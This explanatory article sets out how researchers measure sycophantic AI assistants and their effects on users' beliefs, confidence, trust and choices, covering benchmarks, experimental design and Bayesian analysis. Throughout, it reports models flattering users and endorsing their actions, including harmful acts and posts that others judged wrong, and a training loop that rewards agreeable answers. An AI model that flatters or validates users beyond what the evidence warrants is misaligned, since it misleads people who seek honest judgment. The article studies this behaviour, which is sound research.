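# Measuring how sycophantic AI assistants change users' beliefs and decisions

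## Why counting agreeable answers does not show that users change

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever a user types. Developers then adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers. The answers often lean towards what the user already thinks, and one common explanation is that this adjustment rewards answers that please. Researchers use the term sycophancy for an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts or an impartial judgment warrant. The term describes a pattern in the output and does not imply that the software has a motive.

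Many studies count how often assistants give agreeable answers. Finding out whether those answers change users' beliefs or decisions requires a different kind of evidence.

Factual sycophancy concerns claims that anyone could check, as when an assistant agrees with a user that Nice is the capital of France. Social sycophancy is excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply flatters the user while contradicting their literal words, so a test that measures only agreement would miss it.

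Experts disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, and 94.3% thought sycophancy was a significant problem in current systems. The experts mostly agreed that open flattery counts, but they split over softened criticism and a reassuring tone.

### How a benchmark turns answers into a number

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. Sycophancy benchmarks usually report a proportion, as do the three used in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). SycEval uses questions with known answers and measures how often a model abandons a right answer for a wrong one after the user objects. An older test by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model repeats the opinion a user has just expressed on politics or philosophy. *ELEPHANT* (2025) measures how often a model protects the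 user's self-image when it should correct the user.

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that SycEval's tests of a GPT-4 model, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro found an overall sycophancy rate of 58% of interactions. That total includes cases in which the user was right and the model corrected its mistake.

For social sycophancy, the central count is the first study in Cheng and colleagues. In the preprint, which carries the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the 11 models they tested between March and August 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and seven open models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The researchers gave each model 3,027 requests for personal advice that already had a human reply, from a Reddit commenter or a professional columnist. GPT-4o then acted as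 judge and sorted every reply, human or machine, into one of four classes: explicit endorsement of what the user did or planned, explicit refusal to endorse it, implicit endorsement, and neutral. The score uses only the explicit classes:

endorsement rate = explicit endorsements ÷ (explicit endorsements + explicit refusals)

Humans affirmed users' actions 39% of the time, and the models did so 77% to 94% of the time. The published headline, that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, therefore refers to percentage points. On average, the models affirmed users' actions more than twice as often as humans did.

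A further test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the rate at which humans cleared the poster was zero. The models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. Human readers blamed him, while GPT-4o described his intention to clean up as "commendable". The models could give only a verdict in this test, and when the researchers allowed free text, the rate was 56%. A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature, and the models' average endorsement rate was 47%.

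The size of the gap between models and humans depends partly on which replies the formula excludes. In the advice test, it excludes 57% to 86% of each model's replies, and 68% of the human ones, as implicit or neutral. If every reply stays in the denominator, GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the user in 19% of cases and humans did so in 12%, and two of the smaller models fall below the human rate. Cheng and colleagues excluded these replies because their human annotators agreed on 84% of replies when choosing between the two explicit classes, but on only 49% when choosing among all four. They also tried alternative scorings, and nearly all the models still exceeded the human rate, so the direction of the finding is secure.

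The finding still holds for newer models. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard requests for help with a decision to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model offered more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the researchers found no trend since 2024. Factual sycophancy may have fallen. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used older tests of factual sycophancy on models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found a rate of zero in 22 of 24 combinations of model, prompting method and question type. It still found social sycophancy, though in a sample of only ten prompts.

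A count of agreeable answers can also rise when replies become more polite but their verdicts stay the same. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra reword Reddit comments that told posters they were in the wrong, so that the comments acknowledged the poster's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but scores for social sycophancy, based on measures of validation, indirectness and positive tone, rose sharply. An endorsement rate is less affected by politeness because it measures whether the reply approves of the act. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT.

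### From an answer to a harm

Even a benchmark without these difficulties would describe only text, and several things have to happen before text harms anyone. Suppose Daniel has quarrelled with his manager and asks an assistant whether he is right to resign by an angry letter. For sycophancy to hurt him, the assistant must tell him he is right, and Daniel must notice this, believe it and become more confident. His confidence must change what he intends to do, the intention must change what he does, and the act must turn out badly. The sequence can stop at any of these steps.

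Daniel may never receive the affirming answer, because researchers mostly test models through the access that providers offer to software developers. He uses the consumer app, where the provider adds its own instructions and features. Klem and Peters (2026) compared the two in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. ChatGPT-5.3 gave socially sycophantic replies 81.6% of the time in the consumer app and 63.6% through developer access. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave them less often in the app (60.5%) than through developer access (68.3%). Klem and Peters also cite a review in which 96% of 113 studies had relied mainly on developer access, so the published counts may be too low for one product and too high for another.

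Even if the assistant affirms him, Daniel may skip the sympathetic opening and copy the draft letter below it. Benchmarks cannot detect whether he skipped it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) reviewed the common ways of measuring sycophancy and found none that recorded how people perceive the answers. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello et al., 2026) later introduced a validated scale of perceived sycophancy, which separates uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

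A user may also read the praise but discount it, as shoppers discount a salesman's compliments. In a simple model by Conlon and Schwardmann, users who correctly expect a slant subtract it and keep the information. Flattery distorts a user's choice only when it exceeds what the user is used to or when the user expects none.

A user who believes an agreeable answer may not become more confident either. Daniel may have been certain already, or the same answer may mention a notice period he had forgotten. When a study finds no change, it can be hard to tell which step failed. In a 2025 experiment by Rathje and colleagues, summarised by Iyer, people who discussed a divisive political topic with the default GPT-4o did not come away with significantly more extreme attitudes, while a version instructed to validate them did make attitudes more extreme. Iyer infers that the default model was not sycophantic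 in that setting. The result would have been the same if participants had noticed the model agreeing with them and discounted it.

Daniel may become more certain that his manager wronged him and still plan to stay because the rent is due. He may plan to send the letter, then delete it the next morning. This gap between intention and action matters when interpreting the evidence, because Cheng and colleagues' later experiments on people mostly asked participants how right they felt and what they were willing to do. Sending the letter could also turn out well for Daniel, by bringing an apology or freeing him from a bad job. Even in the Reddit test, the people who judged an author to be wrong were strangers who had heard one side of the story.

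Sycophantic assistants can also have the opposite effect to the one people expect. Conlon and Schwardmann gave participants assistants based on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which favoured each user's initial leaning in the arguments they raised. Yet participants who had leaned in opposite directions made choices that were closer together than those of people who had no chat. Someone who knew only the sycophancy count would probably have expected the choices to move apart, as did 82.3% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result.

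When harm requires many steps, the share of affirming answers that lead to it can be small even if each step is fairly likely. As a hypothetical example, if each of the six steps after the answer followed from the previous one 80% of the time, about a quarter of affirming answers would end in harm (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). If each step followed half the time, fewer than 2% would.

Small fractions still matter when the audience is large, and this worry drives the research. ChatGPT alone had reached a billion weekly users by 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, and several competitors report hundreds of millions. People often ask for advice so that someone will catch their errors. A sycophantic assistant may instead reinforce those errors while seeming impartial. Some participants in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues called the sycophantic assistant "objective" or "fair". The same researchers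 fear a loop in which users rate agreeable answers highly, developers train on those ratings, and the next model agrees more. The concern became public when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Yet Ye and colleagues observe that most empirical studies of sycophancy do not directly measure its effects on users' beliefs.

### The vocabulary of an experiment

Measuring those effects takes an experiment on people. The experiment must randomly assign participants to assistants, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. If participants chose their own assistant, those who picked a flattering one might already have been surer of their views. A control group does not receive the treatment and indicates what would have happened anyway. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the control group made its decisions without any chat.

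In preregistration, researchers file a dated plan of their hypotheses, outcomes and analysis before collecting data. Readers can then see whether the team reported the planned outcome or picked a more striking one afterwards.

Any estimate from a sample carries some error from chance, and a confidence interval expresses how much. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. When Isley and colleagues asked 200 people to rate advice on a seven-point scale, more receptive wording raised the ratings of AI-written replies by 0.13 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.24. The interval excludes zero, so the improvement is probably real, but it may be too small to matter.

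Cohen's d puts results from studies that use different scales into a common unit. It is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their group's average. Suppose certainty on a scale from 0 to 100 averages 74 after a sycophantic chat and 70 in the control group, with a standard deviation of 20. Then d is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the sycophantic group would be more certain than a random person from the control group about 56 times in 100. If the assistant had no effect, this would happen 50 times in 100.

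## Choosing what to measure in the user

A study of sycophancy has about ten outcomes to choose from, and they do not always change together. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They asked for each person's opinion and confidence separately, before and after each chat. How often people changed their opinion did not differ significantly between versions. But people who talked to a version instructed to put accuracy before agreement were more likely to lose confidence than people who talked to the default assistant, a difference the study would have missed if it had measured only opinion.

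### Position, extremity and the gap between users

An attitude position is where a person stands on a question. Researchers usually measure it on a numbered scale, such as 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, asked people how much they supported gun control and, separately, how certain they were. A change in average position shows that an assistant persuaded people in some direction, but not whether they polarised, because that depends on where each person began.

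Attitude extremity is how far a user's attitude is from the midpoint of the scale, in either direction. Divergence is the gap in final choices between people who first leaned in opposite directions. Conlon and Schwardmann measure it as the difference between the two groups' average choices and check whether a chat widens or narrows that difference.

Suppose Ana starts at 6 on a 7-point scale and Ben starts at 2. The midpoint is 4, so each has an extremity of 2.

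| | Ana | Ben | Average position | Average extremity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Each moves outwards | 6.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Both move up | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |

If Ana and Ben each move away from the midpoint by the same amount, they become more extreme and further apart, but their average position doesn't change. This is the pattern people fear from an assistant that tells everyone they are right. If both instead move up the scale by half a point, the assistant has persuaded them in the same direction. Ana becomes more extreme and Ben less so, so their average extremity and the gap between them stay the same.

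A real assistant can give slanted information and be sycophantic at the same time. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, an experiment on attitudes to ranked-choice voting, independently varied whether the information favoured or opposed the policy and whether the tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the information had a strong effect on attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller, separate effect. Slanted information can push supporters and opponents in the same direction, so a study that measured only the gap between them could miss this shift.

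When most of a sample starts on one side, average extremity can suggest polarisation even if the two sides are no further apart. Suppose the scale's midpoint is 4, four people start at 6 and one starts at 2. If all five move up by half a point, average extremity rises from 2 to 2.3, but the gap between the supporters and the opponent is still 4. Extremity also doesn't show when someone switches sides. If a person moves from 4.5 to 3, their extremity score only rises from 0.5 to 1.

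The ends of the scale cause a further problem, known as a ceiling effect. Users who start at 7 and 1 cannot move further apart, so any change, even from careless clicking, brings them closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann faced this problem in three tasks that offered only two options. For some analyses, they replaced the participant's choice with how certain the participant was that a given option was better, which can still rise after someone has settled on that option.

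### Certainty, accuracy and calibration

Certainty is how sure people say they are, whether or not they are right. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had participants rate from 0 to 100 how likely their answer was to be correct. Conlon and Schwardmann asked about certainty in two ways. In one of their tasks, participants decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Someone who sent $2 then said how certain they were that their best decision was within ten cents of $2, and how certain they were that it was above $1.50. A person can be sure that generosity is right but unsure how generous to be, so researchers who report "confidence" need to specify which kind they measured.

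Perceived rightness is easy to confuse with certainty. Cheng and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how right or wrong their behaviour in a conflict had been, and describe higher ratings as greater "conviction". Strictly, the rating measures how right participants thought they were, which is different from how sure they were, since someone can be completely certain that they were half to blame.

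Readers also often treat a rise in certainty as overconfidence. Overconfidence means being surer than one's accuracy justifies, so diagnosing it requires measuring accuracy, which requires a question with a right answer. One of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks provides such a question. It uses two bags of marbles, a Red Bag in which 60% of the marbles are red and a Blue Bag in which 40% are. Someone picks a bag, with the Blue Bag twice as likely to be picked, and draws a red marble from it. The participant estimates the probability that the marble came from the Red Bag. The odds on the Red Bag start at 1 to 2, and a red marble is 1.5 times as likely to be drawn from it as from the Blue Bag. Multiplying gives odds of 1.5 to 2, or a probability of 43%. Participants could earn $3 for an answer within five percentage points of that.

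Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Measuring it takes many answers, because it means checking whether about 80% of the answers people give with 80% certainty are correct. A simpler measure is average certainty minus the percentage of correct answers. If users are 70% certain on average and 60% of their answers are right, they are overconfident by ten points. If a chat then raises their certainty to 80% and their accuracy to 70%, they have learned something but are still overconfident by ten points. If their accuracy stays at 60%, their overconfidence doubles to twenty points.

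In tasks with a right answer, Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatting with their baseline assistant, built on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, made participants both more accurate and more confident, so their greater confidence alone is not a sign of harm. In Batista and Griffiths' rule-discovery experiment, by contrast, the default GPT-5.1 raised participants' confidence even though very few of them found the rule.

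Self-ratings are a less direct measure of overconfidence. According to Batista and Griffiths, Rathje and colleagues ran experiments with four language models and found that people who had talked to agreeable assistants rated themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and "better than average". Random assignment makes the groups about equally intelligent, so the difference in self-ratings must come from the chat. The higher ratings may still be accurate, since some participants may have underrated themselves before the chat.

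### When a rise in confidence is an error

People should become more confident when a good adviser agrees with them. How much more depends on how often the adviser would have agreed even if they were wrong. To calculate the change with Bayes' rule, as in the marble task, one multiplies the starting odds that a view is right by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the view is right than if it is wrong.

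Suppose Daniel, the man who quarrelled with his manager, thinks there is a 60% chance that his contract lets him leave without notice. An honest adviser would agree with him 80% of the time if he were right and 20% of the time if he were wrong. A sycophantic assistant agrees automatically in a share *s* of cases and otherwise answers like the honest adviser. Then:

probability of agreement if Daniel is right = s + 0.8(1 − s)

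probability of agreement if Daniel is wrong = s + 0.2(1 − s)

likelihood ratio of agreement = (s + 0.8(1 − s)) ÷ (s + 0.2(1 − s))

Daniel's starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. If *s* is 0, the ratio is 4, so his new odds are 6 to 1 and his confidence should rise to 86%. The table gives the results for three values of *s*.

| Share of automatic agreement (s) | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Warranted belief after agreement | Warranted belief after disagreement |
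|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 86% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 69% | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | (never happens) |

Sycophancy weakens an assistant's agreement as evidence, but not its disagreement. The assistant disagrees only when it is answering like the honest adviser, so the likelihood ratio of disagreement is 0.2(1 − *s*) ÷ 0.8(1 − *s*), which equals one quarter for any *s* below 1. Objections from a very sycophantic assistant are rare, but Daniel should take them as seriously as objections from an honest adviser.

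A user who becomes more confident after a sycophantic answer is therefore mistaken only if they misjudge *s*. If the assistant agrees automatically half the time and Daniel thinks it never does, he will be 86% sure when he should be 69% sure. A cynic who assumes that an honest adviser always agrees automatically makes the opposite mistake, staying at 60% when 86% is warranted.

Of 100 people in Daniel's position, suppose 60 are right and 40 are wrong. With *s* at 0.5, the assistant agrees with 54 of those who are right and 24 of those who are wrong. It disagrees with the other 6 and 16. If everyone it disagrees with switches to the opposite answer, 70 people end up right (54 + 16), compared with 60 with no adviser and 80 with an honest one. So even users who discount its agreement perfectly do worse with the half-sycophantic assistant than with an honest adviser, though better than with none.

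Users who know *s* are 70% sure of their final answers on average, which matches their accuracy. Users who assume *s* is 0 give the same final answers but are 83% sure of them on average. A study that recorded only choices would find no difference between these two kinds of user.

It also matters whether users are asked how certain they are of their original view or of their final answer. Among users who know *s*, average confidence in the original view stays at 60%, because the falls after disagreement balance the rises after agreement. Among users who assume *s* is 0, it rises to 73%. If people were well calibrated before the chat, a rise in average confidence in their original view is a warning sign, whereas a rise in confidence in their final answer may just mean that they learned something.

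Users in Conlon and Schwardmann's model can correct for a slant they expect and be no worse off, but Daniel cannot work out what the assistant would have answered if it had not agreed automatically, however careful he is.

Small misjudgments can accumulate over a long conversation. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated perfectly rational users who exchanged 100 rounds of messages with a simple program. The study involved no language model or human participants. Users who assumed the program was impartial reached 99% confidence in a falsehood more often than they would have with a truly impartial one, even when only a tenth of its replies were sycophantic. Other simulated users knew the program might be sycophantic and estimated the rate during the conversation. They became falsely certain much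 less often, but still more often than with an impartial program when the true rate was between 10% and 50%. At higher rates, they could easily detect the sycophancy.

In Daniel's example, the assistant agrees without giving reasons, but real assistants usually give some. If the assistant points Daniel to the clause on notice periods, he can read it himself, and the clause is good evidence no matter how sycophantic the assistant is.

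### Intentions, choices and paying for honest answers

An intention is what people say they will do or are willing to do. Cheng and colleagues measured the intention to repair a conflict by having participants rate three statements from 1 to 7: that they should apologise, that they should do something to make things better, and that they should change something about themselves. The answers were closely related, so the researchers combined them into one score. All three statements contain "should", so a high score may reflect a sense of duty more than a plan.

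In two of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues also came a little closer to measuring behaviour. Participants imagined themselves in a stranger's quarrel, read a reply written with GPT-4o, and wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis of these messages, 75% of participants who read a reply blaming them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a reply affirming them. Writing a message takes more effort than ticking a box, but nobody was going to receive it, so apologising had no consequences for the writer.

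Observed choices have consequences for someone, so they show what people do when something is at stake. In Conlon and Schwardmann's giving task, the stranger might receive the money. But a gift of up to $3 may be a poor guide to how someone decides whether to leave a job. Choices are also limited evidence of belief, because two people can send the same amount even if one is convinced and the other has serious doubts. Daniel's two kinds of user similarly gave the same answers with different certainty.

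Incentivised elicitation links payment to answers so that people earn most by answering carefully and honestly. In an ordinary survey, it costs nothing to claim to be 95% sure. Leonard Savage, a statistician, analysed payment rules that remove the temptation to exaggerate in *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* (1971). One such rule starts with $1 and subtracts the square of the error. Someone who reports a probability *r* loses (1 − r)² if the claim turns out to be true and r² if it turns out to be false. If the person's real belief is *p*, the average payment is:

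1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²

Average earnings are highest when the reported probability, *r*, equals the person's actual confidence, *p*. Someone who is 70% sure earns 79 cents on average by reporting 70%, 75 cents by reporting 90%, and 70 cents by reporting 100%.

Rules like this only work when a fact settles who was right. Conlon and Schwardmann did not pay for answers to their certainty questions, because no fact settles how much of $3 a person ought to give away. They did pay participants for guessing what fraction of others had chosen above a threshold. A guess within five percentage points on one randomly chosen question earned 25 cents. To measure preferences, they asked participants after each chat whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation, and acted on one such answer for a random 1% of participants. A 1% chance is a weak incentive, but it gives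 people some reason to answer truthfully.

### Trust, reliance and dependence

Trust is a user's opinion of the assistant. Cheng and colleagues measured it with six questionnaire items on moral trust, such as whether the assistant is truthful and genuine, and four on performance trust, such as whether it is capable and consistent. High trust does not mean that an assistant deserves it. When users in a benchmark pressed for a wrong answer, Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version of GPT-5.4-mini was accurate 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the default. Yet participants in their experiments rated the accuracy-first version lower for trustworthiness, respect and satisfaction, even though GPT-5.6 Sol graded the emails of people who used it for feedback about as good as everyone else's.

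Trust is also a poor measure of influence. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed all participants replies written with GPT-4o but told some that a person had written them. Participants trusted the replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but the sycophantic replies swayed their judgments just as much.

Reliance means acting on an assistant's answer, sometimes without checking it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot whose answers the researchers fixed in advance, three right and three wrong. Participants could look things up elsewhere. The researchers counted accepting a wrong answer as overreliance and rejecting a right one as underreliance. A single acceptance rate would mix the two, since a person who accepts every answer is right to accept half of them. Earlier work had asked people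 whether they used outside sources, which gave noisy data, so Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record the pages participants visited. Some participants checked regardless of the question, and others never did. People with a warm chatbot accepted more wrong answers than those with a neutral one. Participants earned £0.10 per question answered, right or wrong, so they had little financial reason to check.

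Accepting a chatbot's answer is a sign of reliance only if the user did not already hold that answer. When a sycophantic assistant repeats the user's own view, the two will agree at the end even if the user ignored the assistant. Researchers therefore need to record the user's answer before the chat and look for another sign of reliance, such as whether the user stops checking once the assistant has agreed.

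Dependence is a lasting tendency to turn to the assistant in place of one's own judgment or other people. Cheng and colleagues use the word in their title, but their evidence is higher trust and a higher stated likelihood of using the assistant again for similar questions, both measured after a single session. People can trust and reuse a good dictionary without being dependent on it in this sense. To show dependence, a study would have to follow people over time and find, for example, that they had stopped asking friends for advice or made worse decisions when the assistant was unavailable. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) proposes that praise from an assistant gives emotional support in the short term and leads to emotional dependency with long exposure, a theory that only repeated measurements could test.

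### Self-report and questions with no right answer

Many of these outcomes are self-reported, so participants may guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. A pleasant chat may improve participants' mood and raise all their ratings, making trust and certainty seem connected when neither affects the other. Averaging the ratings also assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 6 to 7, which may not be true. Cheng and colleagues repeated their analysis with statistical models that use only the order of the ratings, not the size of the steps between them, and reached the same conclusions.

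A harder problem arises when no one knows the right answer. In their experiments with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues used the verdict of Reddit readers as a substitute. They acknowledge that this verdict may reflect the norms of one population, although their benchmark results held up when paid online workers made the judgments instead. In another of their experiments, people discussed real conflicts from their own lives. No crowd had judged these conflicts, so participants who became more confident that they had been right may have been correct.

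Random assignment partly solves this problem. In the experiment on real conflicts, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the participant's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified, whatever the participant had done. The verdict therefore carried no information about who was at fault, like the agreement of an assistant with *s* equal to 1. Because participants were assigned to a version at random, the two groups should have been in the right about equally often. Yet the group that received approval rated itself about one point higher on the seven-point scale. At least one group must therefore have misjudged itself on average, but the comparison cannot show whether the affirmed group was too easy on itself, the criticised group was too hard on itself, or both.

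The same reasoning applies to divergence on a factual question. If people who lean towards yes and people who lean towards no both become surer, at least one side has moved away from the truth. The argument fails for matters of taste or preference, where one person can be right to send a stranger most of the $3 and another right to keep it.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it is to separate a model's sycophantic shifts from its rational responses to new information, especially on subjective or uncertain matters where nobody can check the answer. To address a similar problem in users, a researcher could ask them before the chat how sure they are of their view, and how often they expect the assistant to agree with someone who is right and with someone who is wrong. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence they should have after it agrees. Users who end up surer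 than that are overreacting by their own standards. Those who match it are consistent, but may still be too confident if they underestimated how often the assistant agrees with people who are wrong.

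## Building the assistants and choosing the comparison

Once researchers have chosen an outcome, they give some participants a sycophantic assistant and the rest something else. The assistants may differ in more than how much they agree with users, and those other differences can also affect the result. The same sycophantic assistant can also seem to change people a lot or hardly at all, depending on what the other participants received.

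### Ways to make an assistant sycophantic

Prewritten replies give researchers the most control. Participants read a short story, or vignette, imagine themselves in it, and then read the reply. For experiments with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues picked four Reddit posts whose writers the community had blamed but GPT-4o had cleared. They used GPT-4o's own replies as the sycophantic versions, then had GPT-4o rewrite each one to reach the opposite verdict, using the human commenter's arguments but keeping the original style. Everyone in a group who read the same story got the same reply, and the researchers could inspect every reply beforehand. The setup is less realistic, though, because participants could not answer back and the quarrel was not theirs.

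In a live chat, participants type their own messages and a model replies. Researchers control the model's behaviour with a system prompt, a standing instruction that participants do not see. Conlon and Schwardmann used two prompts that were identical except for one passage, which encouraged the more sycophantic version to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". They could therefore attribute any difference between the two groups to that passage.

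Live chat resembles ordinary use, but each participant's messages influence the replies, and no two participants read the same ones. A participant who argues well may draw more agreement from any assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore also scored the assistants' first replies to 60 standard opening messages that no participant had edited. Live chats are also hard to repeat exactly, because companies withdraw old models. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, which Conlon and Schwardmann used as a judge, during their project, so they rated the newest models with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

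Researchers can also change the model itself. In fine-tuning, they train it on extra examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Rehani and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic, especially when users expressed vulnerability. Researchers can also use steering vectors, which add a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal calculations while it writes, without changing its weights. Researchers can adjust the pattern's strength. Kirk and colleagues used steering vectors in 2025 to study how the effects of relationships with AI depend on the dose.

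If the strength of the sycophancy is adjustable, a study could compare five levels and test whether users' certainty rises steadily or only above some threshold. But this method requires access to the model's internals, which the companies behind the leading commercial assistants do not give. Retraining can also have side effects. The warmth training studied by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher could reduce accuracy, so users might make worse decisions because of the model's false statements, even if its agreement did not influence them.

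### Why a neutral assistant takes extra work

Default models already tend to side with the user, so deleting the instruction to agree does not produce a neutral assistant. Even replies meant to be neutral can come across as approval, a problem Cheng and colleagues mention in explaining why their study had no neutral group.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built their neutral assistant in two stages. GPT-4o first wrote a reply using a system prompt that contained no instruction about whether to agree. A second call to a language model then removed any validating or affirming language, and participants saw only the edited version.

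Suppose Daniel, who wants to resign by sending an angry letter, describes his quarrel to this assistant. The first draft of its reply might read, "You have every right to be angry. Before you resign, check your notice period and think about how your manager may see the dispute." The second stage would delete the opening sentence and keep the advice.

The team also built a challenging assistant. It used the neutral assistant's system prompt plus a hidden exchange at the start of the conversation, in which a user appeared to ask the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. All three assistants had the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style.

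Removing validation from a reply may leave its information one-sided. If the first draft gave Daniel four reasons to resign and one to stay, an editor that deleted only the praise would leave that ratio unchanged. Researchers who want to rule this out have to count the arguments on each side as well as the affirming phrases. Editing may also make a reply shorter or colder than the sycophantic one.

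The same difficulty arises outside research on sycophancy. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined messages that companion apps send when a user tries to say goodbye. Participants imagined using a fictional app and read either a manipulative farewell taken from a real app or a control message. The researchers rewrote an earlier control message to make it less positive, because a cheerful one would have made the manipulative messages look worse by contrast, even if those messages had no effect of their own.

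### Checking that the assistants differed

A manipulation check tests whether the assistants differed in sycophancy as intended. Without one, a null result is hard to interpret, because the "sycophantic" assistant may have behaved much like the comparison assistant.

Language models can check large numbers of conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments that might come up in their tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4 mark which ones the assistant raised in each of about 10,000 conversations. In an average conversation, 62% of the baseline assistant's arguments favoured the participant's initial leaning, versus 77% for the more sycophantic version. Research assistants rated a random subset of conversations, and their ratings correlated strongly with the model's.

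A check can also show which assistant is unusual. Cheng and colleagues measured how often their two live-chat assistants endorsed the participant's actions at each turn. They also gave the same conversation histories to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without the special instructions. Both models endorsed participants at rates much closer to the sycophantic assistant's than to the critical one's. The sycophantic assistant was therefore something like an ordinary product, while few people would encounter the critical assistant used for comparison in daily life.

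Human raters can judge qualities that a count of arguments misses. Rehani and colleagues developed the Social Sycophancy Scale for this purpose. Its eight statements cover three facets:

| Facet | What raters judge |
|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed with it, or questioned the user's assumptions |
| Obsequiousness | Whether it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please, or tried to get into the user's good graces |
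| Excitement | Whether it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to take part |

The team began with 30 statements drawn from earlier research and dictionary definitions. In the first study, 291 people each read a conversation about a stressful situation and rated the chatbot on all 30. The researchers then used factor analysis to look for groups of statements whose ratings rose and fell together, and found three. A second study of 291 people reduced the list to eight statements. In the third, 295 new participants rated new conversations, and a model with three related facets fitted their ratings better than a model with one.

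The second and third studies also tested whether the scale could distinguish a chatbot instructed to agree and flatter from one instructed to challenge the user. In the second study, the sycophantic chatbot averaged 4.09 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the challenging one averaged 2.70. The standard deviation was about 0.6, so Cohen's d was 2.32. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than one of the challenging chatbot about 95% of the time. The difference was largest for uncritical agreement (d = 2.17) and obsequiousness (d = 1.85) and much smaller for excitement (d = 0.46). In the third study, the overall difference was smaller but still very large (d = 1.57).

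These figures compare two extremes, a sycophantic chatbot and one instructed to challenge users. Two of the three statements about agreement concern whether the chatbot disagreed or questioned assumptions, so the challenging chatbot is bound to score low on them. A neutral assistant that never disagreed would score higher, even if it never flattered anyone. The gap of d = 2.32 therefore doesn't show how far the sycophantic chatbot was from neutral.

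Rehani and colleagues also had GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 apply the scale to 838 conversations. The models separated the two chatbots even more sharply, with d between 4.47 and 5.09, but they may have been worse at telling the facets apart. Human raters had seen only a modest difference in excitement, whereas the models' ratings gave d between 3.56 and 3.72. Perhaps a model that recognises a conversation as sycophantic gives it high marks on every facet. Model judges seem reliable for confirming that two assistants differ, but their facet scores need checking against human ones.

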